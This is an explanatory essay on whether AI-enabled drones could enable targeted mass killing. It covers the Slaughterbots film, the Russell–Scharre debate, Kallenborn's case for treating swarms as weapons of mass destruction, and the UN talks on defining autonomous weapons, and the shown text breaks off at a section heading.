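# AI-enabled drones and targeted mass killing: how feasible it is and how governments have responded

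## What is claimed, and the terms of the debate

AI-enabled drones are uncrewed aircraft in which software does some of the flying, searching or attacking that a human pilot would otherwise do. Since 2017, some researchers and campaigners have warned that such drones, combined with facial recognition and personal data, could let a few people kill a large number of chosen civilians. The best-known warning is *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film released in November 2017 by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

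In the fictional film, a company executive on stage demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and attacks a mannequin. He promises that nothing can stop his product and that a bulk order could kill half a city. In the news reports that follow, unknown attackers use the drones against members of the US Congress and later against student activists. Russell appears at the end to tell viewers that the technologies in the story already exist and only need combining and shrinking.

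Russell explained the film's origin in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A senior US Defense Department official had assured him that autonomous weapons posed no risk of taking over the world like Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell took this as a sign that officials had not understood what he and his colleagues were warning about, and he thought a video would make it clear. He wrote a one-page treatment, a production company turned it into a script and added the executive's sales pitch, and the institute paid for the film. The drones on screen are all computer-generated.

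Russell presented the film in Geneva in the week that more than 70 countries met there under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty framework for the international talks on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, hosted the event, according to Cussins's report for the Future of Life Institute, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (2017). The aim, according to Common Dreams (2017), was to put more pressure on the government experts at the meeting. The institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) reported that the original film had received over 70 million views.

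### Three claims

Russell told Crowder that the film was meant to show how autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction, since whoever owns them can launch as many as they want. The term "weapon of mass destruction" is a legal and political category built around nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre soon disputed whether small drones belong in it. CHAI, Russell's own research centre, instead described the film's subject as "targeted assassinations and terrorist attacks" in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017). Describing the sequel in *Special Newsletter*, Jones (2021) wrote of "scalable violence against a specific group, individual, or population". That phrase contains three separate claims, which would require very different capabilities from the technology.

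To kill named individuals, an attacker starts with a list of people and needs software that can tell one face from all others, in any light and from any angle. The drone also has to search in the right place, and a photograph does not show where someone is. The warnings therefore emphasize personal data, including the home addresses that data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information) hold on ordinary people. The typical failure is a false match, in which the software mistakes a stranger for the intended victim and the drone kills the stranger instead. Assassination is old, but assassinating a great many people at once would be new and would require accurate information about every one of them.

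Killing members of a group defined by some trait is harder to classify, because the difficulty depends on the trait. A military uniform is designed to be seen, but political opinion is not visible, so an attacker who wanted to kill a party's supporters would have to identify them from records and would then face the difficulties just described of working from a list of names. The student activists in the film are victims of this sort. Ethnicity and religion fall between these cases. Software might guess them from appearance or dress, but it would often include people outside the group and miss people in it, though an attacker whose purpose was terror might not care about these errors.

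Killing whoever is present requires the least capable software. At most, the software must distinguish people from the background, and it does not need facial recognition. An anti-personnel mine cannot make even that distinction. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts mines among the most common weapons with autonomous functions, because a trigger sets them off without further human involvement. The difficulty lies in how many weapons an attacker can field together and how many of them get past any defences.

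Russell's argument is strongest on scale. He compared autonomous killing to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the task and the company buys more hardware as needed. In ordinary drone warfare, the supply of pilots limits the number of attacks. Autonomy would remove that limit, but others, such as production and defences, would remain. An attacker who does not care who dies already has bombs and guns, so it is more useful to compare autonomous drones with those weapons than with no attack at all.

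Russell also said that such a weapon could be far less reliable than a self-driving car and still serve its purpose. That is fair if the attacker wants many deaths and does not care who dies, but much less convincing if the aim is to kill one particular person. Evidence about one kind of attack also may not apply to the other. A battlefield report of drones attacking everyone in an area is relevant to indiscriminate killing, but it does not show whether software can find a named person in a crowd. Good facial recognition test scores are relevant to finding that person, but not to whether drones can kill everyone in an area.

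### States and non-state groups

Who the attacker is matters as much as who the victims are. A state has engineers, factories and test sites. It usually also holds identity photographs and population registers, which cover its own citizens far better than foreigners. Russell compared mass-producing the film's weapon to a wartime crash project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and only governments run such projects. For a large state, then, technical feasibility matters less than whether law, fear of retaliation or its own institutions would hold it back.

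Treaties and diplomatic pressure have little direct effect on non-state armed groups (organised groups outside government, such as insurgents and terrorist organisations). But these groups have fewer skilled people than states do, often have to work in secret, and must mostly rely on what they can buy or capture. Lone attackers face the same limits more severely.

Russell's claims about such groups were more modest than his film might suggest. He told Crowder in 2017 that it would become easier for them to make autonomous weapons in small quantities, but that anyone doing so "may as well" fly them by hand, since human pilots were more effective for the time being. Autonomy becomes necessary only when there are too many weapons for pilots to handle. The pilots' advantage may not last, but the rest of the reasoning does not depend on the date. A small group gains most from autonomy when it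 uses large numbers of weapons, which it is badly placed to do.

A small group could avoid this difficulty by using weapons that states have developed. If armies buy autonomous anti-personnel drones in bulk, some will be sold on, stolen or copied. The sequel relies on this possibility, with Jones describing a future in which the weapons have become the tool of choice for "any group" as well as for militaries. The claim that a few people could carry out a mass killing can therefore mean either that they build the weapons themselves or that they acquire what a state has built. Arms and export controls apply mainly to the second case.

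### From remote control to autonomy

The word "drone" covers machines that differ greatly in what they leave to the operator. Russell acknowledged to Crowder that, strictly speaking, a drone is a remotely piloted vehicle. He said American officials disliked the word being applied to autonomous weapons because they did not want their remotely piloted aircraft covered by a treaty.

With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches through the camera, chooses the target and controls the attack. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap version that its operator steers using the camera's picture. In attacks on the Ukrainian city of Kherson, drone operators watched live video, singled out people who were visibly civilians and dropped explosives on them. Onmanorama (2025) reported that drone attacks had killed nearly 150 civilians in the city and 16 other localities. Drone operators have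 therefore already killed considerable numbers of civilians deliberately, without software choosing the targets.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen. For example, an operator marks a truck on the screen, and the drone flies itself into it.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some loitering munitions, which are flying weapons that circle over an area until there is something to attack, meet this definition and others do not. According to UNODA, either an operator on the ground or automated sensors on board may locate the target. A munition whose sensors choose the target is an autonomous weapon system, while one that only flies to a target the operator has chosen is using terminal guidance. Two identical airframes can therefore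 be classified differently, and wreckage or video from an attack will often not show whether a particular weapon was autonomous.

Whether a weapon is autonomous is a separate question from whether it contains AI. UNODA points out that autonomy does not require AI, and that some systems with simple autonomous functions are decades old. A weapon that uses AI is also not necessarily autonomous, since the program may only highlight objects in a video feed and leave the choice of target to the operator.

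A swarm is several drones that coordinate with one another. For example, rescue drones might divide a hillside between them and share out the remaining ground when one has to land. Ten pilots flying ten drones at the same building are not operating a swarm, and neither is a light show in which each aircraft follows its own pre-set path. Coordination is separate from target selection. A swarm can wait for a person to choose its target, and a large number of autonomous drones can attack without exchanging information. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are autonomous and also work as a swarm, which combines two difficult capabilities, but some of the attacks the film warns about would need only one of them.

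### No agreed definition

The definition of an autonomous weapon system given above is common and close to the US Defense Department's wording, but states have not agreed on any definition, according to UNODA. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), found three main approaches to writing one. France has reserved the term for systems able to change their own rules of operation, which excludes almost everything now in use. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) uses a broad definition that covers any weapon that detects a target and applies force to it on the basis of sensor inputs "rather than an immediate human command". Someone using the French definition can therefore say that autonomous weapons do not exist while a campaigner says they are decades old, even though the two may agree about what every existing weapon does.

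States came closer to agreement in September 2026, when the group of government experts that meets under the CCW adopted by consensus a report with a paragraph characterising lethal autonomous weapon systems. The paragraph covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, without a human operator stepping in. News coverage treated this as a definition; The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text "defining" the weapons. The Red Cross committee, ICRC (2026), had also used the word "definition" when writing approvingly of the draft. However, in a machine-made United Nations transcript of the session, the chair of the talks calls the paragraph "a working characterization", and Türkiye put on record that it took the wording as descriptive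 and without prejudice to later understandings.

Aurel Sari, a legal scholar, judged the result a mixed success in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which tied them closely to the weapon. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. Sari argues that in a network where one sensor spots a candidate target, another confirms it and a third machine fires, it may be impossible to say in advance which combination of parts is the autonomous weapon. The emphasis on capability broadens the definition further, since a sensor may count simply because it could feed into an attack.

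The weapon in *Slaughterbots* raises a different problem of definition. Under the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, a system still counted as autonomous when a human operator set the parameters of its targets. During the final session the chair said that a system still meets the characterisation if it decides for itself what to attack within a category of targets. He contrasted this with a specific group of targets that the people planning the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A drone carrying the photograph of a named politician fits neither description well. A human chose the victim, but software decides which of the people in front of it is that victim, and a deadly error can occur at that step. The drone is autonomous under the ordinary definition given earlier, because it finds and attacks its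 victim with no further human involvement, but whether it is autonomous on the chair's account is open to argument.

The characterisation is not yet binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the CCW's review conference agreed in November 2026 only to develop an instrument whose legal status is unsettled. A narrower category, anti-personnel autonomous weapons, also recurs in the debate. These are designed or used to attack people rather than vehicles or objects. The ICRC (2026) wants a ban on such weapons in particular, and all three claims about mass killing concern them.

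### What the evidence can show

The evidence on these claims comes in several forms, and people on both sides have drawn more from each than it supports. A scenario like *Slaughterbots* shows roughly what would follow if drones were cheap, found people reliably and nothing stopped them. This can be worthwhile, since an official thinking of Skynet may never have considered that possibility. But the film is not evidence that those conditions hold. An executive in the film says that the drones are unstoppable, and when Crowder asked about that line, Russell replied, "of course, he would say that". Russell added that he knew of no effective countermeasures, a factual claim that needs evidence from outside the story.

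The value of a test depends on how closely its conditions resemble the case in question. A recognition program that does well on clear, front-facing photographs may not do well from a moving aircraft. Because software is improving quickly, a system's failure several years ago is weak evidence about how a current system would perform.

A record of past attacks does not show everything that is possible. An absence of cases may mean that an attack is too difficult, but it may also mean that the police stopped it or that the people inclined to try found a gun easier. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to "growing reports" of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but in each case it is an open question whether a person or a program chose the target, and often only those who launched or built the weapon know. Even a confirmed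 case would establish only what one army could do with its own supply lines and engineers, and it would take much more argument to show that a handful of people acting in secret could do the same.

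## Arguments from scenarios and definitions

The claim that autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction rests on an argument about labour. Russell presented it to governments in 2015, when the CCW invited him to Geneva as an AI expert. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls doubting that moral appeals would persuade governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he looked for an argument based on national self-interest. He took biological weapons as his model. In 1966 a group of American scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson that such weapons would become cheap and widespread once somebody perfected them. Richard Nixon renounced them three years later, after coming to believe that they would reduce American security. Russell hoped the major powers would reason the same way about small autonomous weapons.

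### The scaling argument

Most weapons need people to operate them. Someone has to aim a rifle, and a remotely piloted drone occupies its pilot for the whole flight. An attacker who wants many more victims therefore has to recruit, train and organise many more people. Autonomous weapons don't need these operators, so one person can launch a whole stock of them at once. Russell concludes that the number of victims would then depend only on how many weapons someone could buy, and he calls the result "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

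The word "most" in the first premise matters because very few operators can already kill enormous numbers of people with some weapons, as when a single bomber crew destroyed much of Hiroshima. Russell answers that nuclear weapons leave a ruined city and cross an obvious threshold. Autonomous weapons could be used in any quantity, so the killing could increase gradually without passing a point that other governments recognised as a catastrophe. They would also leave buildings standing, and an attacker could direct them at one ethnic or religious group. The combination of few operators, adjustable scale and a choice of victims would be new.

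Operators also restrain violence because they can refuse to take part. Scharre, who disagrees with Russell about much else, accepted this point in Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). He said that Chinese troops fired on civilians in the Tiananmen Square massacre, but that some security forces would not shoot their own friends and families when the communist governments of Eastern Europe were falling. He called the worry that autonomous weapons could remove this check on dictators "very valid". This argument does not depend on low prices, since a dictator with plenty of money and soldiers might still want weapons that cannot disobey.

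The scaling argument doesn't apply to all autonomous weapons. Russell said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* that he was not too worried about swarms of autonomous tanks, which he regarded mainly as weapons for wars between major powers. Tanks are very expensive even without crews, so their price still limits their numbers. He told Crowder that a treaty might ban only anti-personnel weapons and allow autonomy in submarine warfare or air combat, where the potential for mass destruction "doesn't apply so much".

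### What else must hold

If weapons need no operators, the number of weapons determines how many people can be killed only if nothing else limits the killing. At least four other conditions must hold: the weapons must be cheap to mass-produce, they must work reliably without supervision, defences must be weak, and an attacker must want to kill on this scale.

Russell himself identified mass production as the barrier, telling Breaking Defense that the technology for a working prototype already existed. Forecasts have differed enormously. When Russell prepared his 2015 presentation, campaigners and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. In 2017 the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Some of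 this disagreement may come from people imagining different machines. A laboratory demonstration, a weapon that an army would trust in combat and a product that a factory can make cheaply are separate achievements, and a forecast for one is of little use for the others.

The argument also depends on the weapons working without human supervision. Russell treats unreliability as wastage, in which some weapons fail and the rest succeed. That is reasonable if the failures are independent. But copies of the same program share the same faults, so conditions that cause one drone to fail may cause a large autonomous force to fail all at once. This makes the force's results harder to predict than a simple success rate implies. Human pilots also make mistakes, but not all the same ones, and they can adapt when something goes wrong.

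Defences similarly affect how the number of victims grows with the number of weapons. An attacker who buys enough drones will eventually overcome a defence that can stop only a fixed number, but extra drones achieve much less against a building that protects everyone inside regardless of how many are outside. Russell's conclusion depends on defences being close to the first kind.

The last condition is a willing attacker, which the scaling argument does not address. That argument is about how killing might become cheaper, which matters only if the current cost is deterring some people or governments. A government that could already massacre a population and has chosen not to may have reasons that cheaper weapons would not change.

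### Scharre's four objections

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group behind the American policy on autonomy in weapons and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He replied to the film in December 2017 in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. In the opening, which CNAS reprinted in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he grants that the film "works great" as propaganda but says it fails as an argument for a ban.

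Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the core of Scharre's case, a list of four assumptions the film makes: governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction, there are no effective defences, governments cannot keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands, and terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks. Scharre considered them "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

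The film's plot depends on all four conditions on Scharre's list, or something close to them, because its unidentified attackers use sophisticated weapons made for armies. Russell's wider warning depends on fewer. A dictator who turned such weapons on his own citizens would need mass production and weak defences, but he would not have to steal the weapons and would already have an organisation capable of a coordinated attack. Scharre's list therefore weakens the film's scenario more than the warning about governments.

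His first item combines a prediction about factories with a claim about motive. A government might order small autonomous drones in bulk for use only against enemy soldiers, and a later government could use the same stock for a massacre. Armies at war already buy small piloted drones in very large numbers. Choussat (2026), writing for the online publication AI Frontiers, expects the contest between drones and drone defences to push governments gradually towards greater autonomy until they have created "an entirely new class of WMD". On this view, nobody needs to plan a weapon for mass killing. But this is a forecast about an arms race, and governments could also respond to the same pressures with weapons aimed at vehicles, radars and other drones.

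Some governments have been willing to kill civilians on a large scale. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drones and weapons of mass destruction, cites the firebombing of Dresden, the Syrian government's chemical attacks and several genocides in Africa. He concludes that some states would develop autonomous drone swarms despite the danger to civilians. But governments have managed mass killing with older weapons, so his examples do not settle whether a government would prefer drones.

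Scharre and Russell contradicted each other on defences. Scharre said that every military technology has a countermeasure, that the US government was already working on many ways to stop small drones, and that even chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film. Russell told Crowder that the Defense Department had been looking for effective defences for more than a decade and that he knew of none. When Crowder suggested sending up defensive drones, Russell replied that they would have to be stationed almost everywhere an attack might happen.

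Scharre and Russell could both be partly right. Scharre's examples show that small drones can be stopped, while Russell's objection is about protecting everyone, everywhere, before an attack begins. Wire over a window protects the people behind it but not people in the street. In 2019 Scharre also told Breaking Defense that "the bigger the threat becomes", the more reason people have to invest in countermeasures. This is a good argument against assuming that the world will still be unprepared when the weapon is mature, but it is less reassuring about the first large attack, which might come before the investment.

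Scharre's third objection applies only to military products, which he thought governments could guard much as they guard other advanced weapons. He also wrote that nothing can keep the underlying technology from would-be terrorists, and he thought hobby drones and free software had already made crude improvised weapons impossible to stop. He compared crude autonomous weapons to the cars that terrorists drive into crowds, which are deadly and widely available but not weapons of mass destruction.

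Russell's disagreement is about quantity. He told Crowder that recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but that the treaty against those weapons has succeeded because it keeps large amounts off the market. He wanted the same for autonomous weapons, with manufacturers verifying customers' identities and reporting large orders. Without a ban, he said in 2019, legal mass production could make lethal swarms as easy to obtain as assault rifles. Kallenborn draws a similar comparison with the AK-47, which spread to unstable regions worldwide. How well a treaty would restrain terrorists is a separate dispute. Russell and Scharre agreed more than their headlines suggested, since both expected small groups to be able to make a few crude weapons and neither thought such groups could make a huge arsenal of good ones.

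The remaining constraint is terrorists' ability to carry out a large coordinated attack, which Scharre regarded as a limit on the organisations themselves. Russell's argument implies that software could do some of the organising, since the weapons would not need a trained team to guide them. Autonomy would therefore reduce the number of skilled people needed during an attack. Software would not do all the preparation, which includes raising money and keeping the plan secret, and autonomy's effect on that work is much less clear.

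### The response and the rejoinder

Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2018. They reversed Scharre's title to say why readers *should* fear slaughterbots, and answered him point by point. They also defended the decision to make a film at all, citing the defence officials who had thought only of Skynet. They called the Skynet risk "completely unconnected" to the risk of people using autonomous weapons as WMD (quoted in Weber, 2023, *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*). They argued that if the officials in charge of such programmes had misunderstood the issue, the public and its elected representatives could not be expected to make good decisions about it.

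This is a fair defence of the film as communication. Jutta Weber, who studies media and technology at Paderborn University, also defends it. She argues that Hollywood's conscious, evil machines exaggerate what AI can do and so distract people from the harm that ordinary software could cause, and that *Slaughterbots* is more realistic. There is some evidence that the film was persuasive. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that many of his AI colleagues took the fictional sales presentation for a real one. He thought their mistake reflected the state of the technology in 2017. It may equally reflect the quality of the computer graphics, and a scene can look plausible to AI experts while getting defences or terrorist organisations wrong.

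Scharre's rejoinder, which appears in part in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), was friendlier than his original article. He thanked the four for a thorough reply and said that people who agree about what is technologically feasible can still disagree strongly about what will happen. He thought the differences had as much to do with politics, sociology and how institutions react to technology as with engineering.

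Scharre (2018) also predicted more attacks like two recent ones by non-state groups, one with home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with remote-controlled boats on a tanker in the Red Sea. He expected the attacks to grow larger and the drones to become more autonomous and eventually cooperate as swarms. But he did not think such groups were likely to reach a scale at which it would be "reasonable" to call the drones weapons of mass destruction.

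Much of the disagreement is about facts that evidence could settle, at least in principle, without a theory of anyone's motives. Tests and wars can show whether a factory can make reliable autonomous drones cheaply, how many of them a given defence stops, and how much of a city that defence can cover. Records of thefts, smuggling and captured weapons can help show whether governments can keep control of their stocks.

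Other disagreements are about intentions, such as whether a government would order weapons for killing civilians or a terrorist group would prefer drones to a truck bomb. The answers depend on what each wants and fears. Past conduct is some guide, but a new weapon can change their choices. Institutions' reactions are even harder to predict, because they depend on the threat itself. If governments take the danger seriously, they may build defences and restrict sales, which would make the warning look exaggerated in hindsight.

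Scharre also did not say how many deaths would make the label reasonable, so if an attack killed far more people than any earlier drone attack by a terrorist group, he and Russell could each say that it confirmed his own view. His forecast is also vague about timing. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Scharre said that a shift to swarm warfare was probably coming "over the next several decades". He described the drones then flying in Ukraine as mostly remotely controlled and not working together. However, his timetable was for cooperating machines on a battlefield, and Russell's scaling argument does not require the drones to cooperate.

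### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Whether AI-enabled drones count as weapons of mass destruction depends on the definition. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, reports that the researcher Seth Carus counted 20 definitions used by the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical, and sometimes radiological or explosive. Others cover any weapon that can kill or destroy on a massive scale. A list makes clear which weapons count but gives no basis for adding new ones. A definition based on effect can cover new weapons, but it may also cover things that nobody would normally include, such as the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

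The United Nations definition of 1948, which Kallenborn dates to 1946, combines the two approaches. It covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other weapons named. Carus regards this definition as authoritative. Drones could qualify, but only if their destructive effect is comparable. The definition does not depend on whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from soldiers.

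American criminal law is far broader. Del Terzo and Dunne (2025), in *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, explain that the main criminal statute, 18 USC 2332a, covers explosive devices such as bombs and grenades as well as chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It sets no minimum scale of harm. Prosecutors used it against Timothy McVeigh for the Oklahoma City bombing, and courts have applied it to people who had pipe bombs. A single drone carrying a bomb would therefore seem to qualify whether or not it was autonomous, so the statute is of almost no help in deciding what sets a swarm apart.

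Other American statutes are narrower. Two that Del Terzo and Dunne discuss require a weapon to be intended for, or capable of, killing or seriously injuring "a significant number of people", a phrase Congress never defined. Another covers only chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the materials for making them. The same conventionally armed drone could thus count as a WMD in a criminal trial but not under a law about stopping weapons shipments, so what an official or campaigner means by the label depends on which definition they are using.

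### Kallenborn's case

Kallenborn thought none of these definitions could settle whether drone swarms are WMD, so he asked why people separate WMD from conventional weapons. He identified three reasons: the degree of harm, moral objections, and an unusual way of causing injury, such as disease or radiation. He then compared swarms with WMD on each. A US Air Force research centre published his study in May 2020, and he thanked Russell, among others, for comments.

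He concluded that only armed, fully autonomous swarms, whose drones both move and choose targets by themselves, belong in the category. He excluded unarmed swarms because they are not weapons, and swarms whose human operators choose the targets because he considered them morally no different from any other long-range weapon. Even fully autonomous swarms fail the last comparison, since their drones would normally kill with ordinary explosives or bullets. His case therefore rests on the scale of harm and on the inability to tell civilians from soldiers.

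Kallenborn's claim about scale resembles Russell's. Kallenborn argues that a swarm can exceed "any arbitrary threshold" for mass destruction because more drones can always be added. One objection is that the same is true of rifles. A possible answer is that the drones in a swarm coordinate, so there is a case for treating the swarm as a single weapon, unlike a thousand soldiers with rifles, who are clearly separate armed people.

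That answer excludes a large number of autonomous drones that never communicate, because they would not be a swarm, although they might kill just as many people. Kallenborn partly addresses this by saying his conclusion implies that any lethal autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify. But if so, coordination matters little to the argument, which again depends on the number of weapons one attacker can launch.

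Kallenborn acknowledged that his evidence about scale was thin. He found no example of a true swarm being used in an attack. In the article for the Modern War Institute, he pointed to Intel's drone displays, which grew about twentyfold between 2016 and 2018, as a sign of how easily numbers can increase. The displays show that one company can keep many aircraft in the air together, but they are weak evidence about swarms. Nobody tries to shoot the drones down, and light shows are usually pre-programmed. Kallenborn's own study puts such drones in a different category, drones "en masse".

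Kallenborn also said that the harm from a drone swarm would depend on its size, its weapons and the defences it met. A small swarm might do very little, but he argued that this does not disqualify swarms as WMD, because almost all traditional WMD can also come in trivial amounts, such as a tiny quantity of poison. Still, he considered swarms less lethal than traditional WMD and thought the variety of possible defences made them a poor substitute for nuclear weapons as a deterrent. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) places swarms alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear ones.

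Kallenborn's second argument is that software may misjudge whether a target is lawful. It would have to distinguish a soldier's rifle from a farmer's rake, perhaps in rain or smoke. Even correctly identifying a rifle would not be enough, since farmers may own rifles and guerrillas may look like farmers. A sick or wounded soldier may no longer be a lawful target. Errors could also spread if one drone mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one and passed the mistake to the rest. Kallenborn compares such failures to a change in the wind that carries a chemical agent into a town.

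Kallenborn considered the opposing view of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argues that machines might eventually distinguish civilians from combatants better than people do, because they are expendable and so can take more risks before firing, do not panic, and can combine information from many sensors. Kallenborn replied that several of these advantages depend on a level of judgement that machines did not yet have. He also accepted that the risk depends on the setting. A gun turret fixed in the zone between North and South Korea is unlikely to meet a civilian, and warships on the open sea are easier to recognise than fighters in a village. Mobile weapons are riskier because they may leave the area in which their use was acceptable.

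Kallenborn concludes in his study that these swarms will be indiscriminate "in the near term" and might improve with better technology, but in both articles he calls them "inherently" incapable of telling civilian from military targets. His evidence supports only the more cautious claim, since most of it concerns the limits of software. Developers can change a drone's recognition software, and have had years to improve it since 2020, whereas no one can program a nuclear explosion to spare civilians. If the software became good enough at telling targets apart, half of Kallenborn's reason for calling the swarm a WMD would disappear, though it could still kill as many people.

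### Precise or indiscriminate

Kallenborn's second ground is also hard to reconcile with the film that started the debate. The executive in *Slaughterbots* boasts that his drones let the buyer "separate the good guys from the bad", as Weber quotes him, and Russell lists "selective" among the features that make such weapons dangerous. Fearing a weapon because it picks out its victims accurately is inconsistent with fearing it because it cannot, unless the two fears concern different tasks.

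A drone could be good at matching faces to photographs but very bad at judging whether a person is a lawful target, which depends on what that person is doing and what the law allows. For example, it might recognise a particular student activist every time but have no way to determine that killing her is a crime.

The laws of war make a similar separation. Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may not deliberately attack civilians or use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A drone that strikes farmers because it mistakes rakes for rifles raises the problem of indiscriminate weapons. When a drone kills exactly the civilians on its user's list, it has worked as intended and the user has deliberately attacked civilians. Better software would reduce the danger of mistaken strikes but increase the danger of deliberate attacks on civilians.

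Russell came to regard both sides' focus on targeting accuracy as "misguided". Early campaigners warned of robots shooting children holding toy guns, and the American and British delegations in Geneva answered that automated identification could protect civilians by making attacks more precise. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell objected that the delegations were assuming the new weapons would be used much as remotely piloted drones are now. If different people use them more often and for different purposes, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves. The objection is sound, but it weakens Kallenborn's argument, in which poor accuracy is a defining fault.

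Kallenborn's concern is most relevant to an army that is trying to obey the law and might kill civilians by mistake, while Russell's applies to an attacker who deliberately targets civilians. Accuracy hardly matters for an attacker who would kill anyone present, so only the claim about scale applies there. Anyone who calls autonomous drones weapons of mass destruction should therefore say which of these attackers they mean, because a rule requiring better target recognition would help only with the first.

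### Does a wider term lose its force?

Many scholars objected to the term "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) before anyone applied it to drones. It groups together weapons with very different effects, so a government with evidence only of chemical weapons can speak of WMD and let the public imagine a nuclear bomb. Critics say this happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Adding drones that carry a small explosive would widen the range of effects further, and people may then no longer take the term as a sign of an exceptional threat.

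Kallenborn replied that the usual alternatives, such as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear", are more precise but have the same fault, because they group an attacker who throws acid with a government that has a nuclear arsenal. He also argued that they give no principle for deciding whether a new weapon should be treated similarly, while "mass destruction" at least names a property that one can look for in an unfamiliar weapon.

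His other reply relies on a 2012 *Washington Post* poll about Syria. Only 17 per cent of respondents supported American military involvement in general, but support rose to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people and to 70 per cent if it lost control of its stockpile. Kallenborn argues that because the questions named chemical weapons, the public was not confusing them with nuclear ones under a misleading umbrella term. The poll does show that people reacted strongly without the phrase "WMD", but it cannot show why, and decades of hearing chemical weapons described as WMD may have contributed. The poll also did not measure how people would react to drones, which many of them know from civilian uses such as filming weddings.

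Kallenborn's broader reason for keeping the term is that it comes with a successful system of arms control. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whereas China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of the treaty banning landmines. He suggests that similar treaties, norms and threats of punishment might help control autonomous swarms. But governments negotiated the treaties on these weapons separately, and may have accepted them because they already thought the weapons horrifying or of limited military use. If so, the label reflects a consensus that already existed, and applying it to a weapon that armies are eager to have would not create one.

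Classifying armed, fully autonomous swarms as WMD would have modest immediate legal effects. Kallenborn pointed out that the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty forbid placing WMD in space or on the ocean floor but do not define the term, so the classification would extend those bans to the swarms. Neither treaty covers an attack on people in a city. He also wanted the US government to declare such swarms WMD, include them in the work of its counter-WMD agencies, and debate whether their use on civilians could justify military intervention. These steps would be political choices, and a government could take most of them without using the WMD label. Kallenborn conceded that compliance would be hard to check because full autonomy exists mainly in computer code.

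The critics gained a new example on 15 December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and its main precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction. Brendan Green, a political scientist who studies nuclear policy, told PolitiFact that, given the history of the term, the designation was "not even close to reasonable". Del Terzo and Dunne note that an executive order cannot change the definitions Congress has written, although it can redirect government agencies and may help to justify the use of soldiers. A president could presumably apply the label to drones in the same way, with the same uncertain effect in court.

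Their analysis of fentanyl also helps clarify the argument about drones. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, caused an estimated 72,776 overdose deaths in the United States in 2023, but these resulted from a vast number of separate sales, none of which killed a mass of people. Handguns likewise account for tens of thousands of deaths a year, and nobody calls a handgun a WMD. A high combined death toll from many small weapons is not enough to make them a WMD. Russell's version of the claim avoids this objection because he imagines one person causing an enormous number of deaths by typing a command. By that test, drones that can each kill only a few people would still qualify if a single decision could set enough of them to work. Whether it could is a practical question that a definition cannot answer.

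## Technical reviews of autonomous swarms

The scaling argument depends on one person being able to deploy many drones at once. Most of the relevant technical reviews concern swarms, in which the drones also coordinate with one another. Reviewers broadly agree that coordinating drones have flown in many tests and that armies have made little use of them outside testing. They disagree about how close wider military use is, partly because they define a swarm differently and partly because some assess the technology while others assess the threat.

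### Reviews from 2018 to 2024

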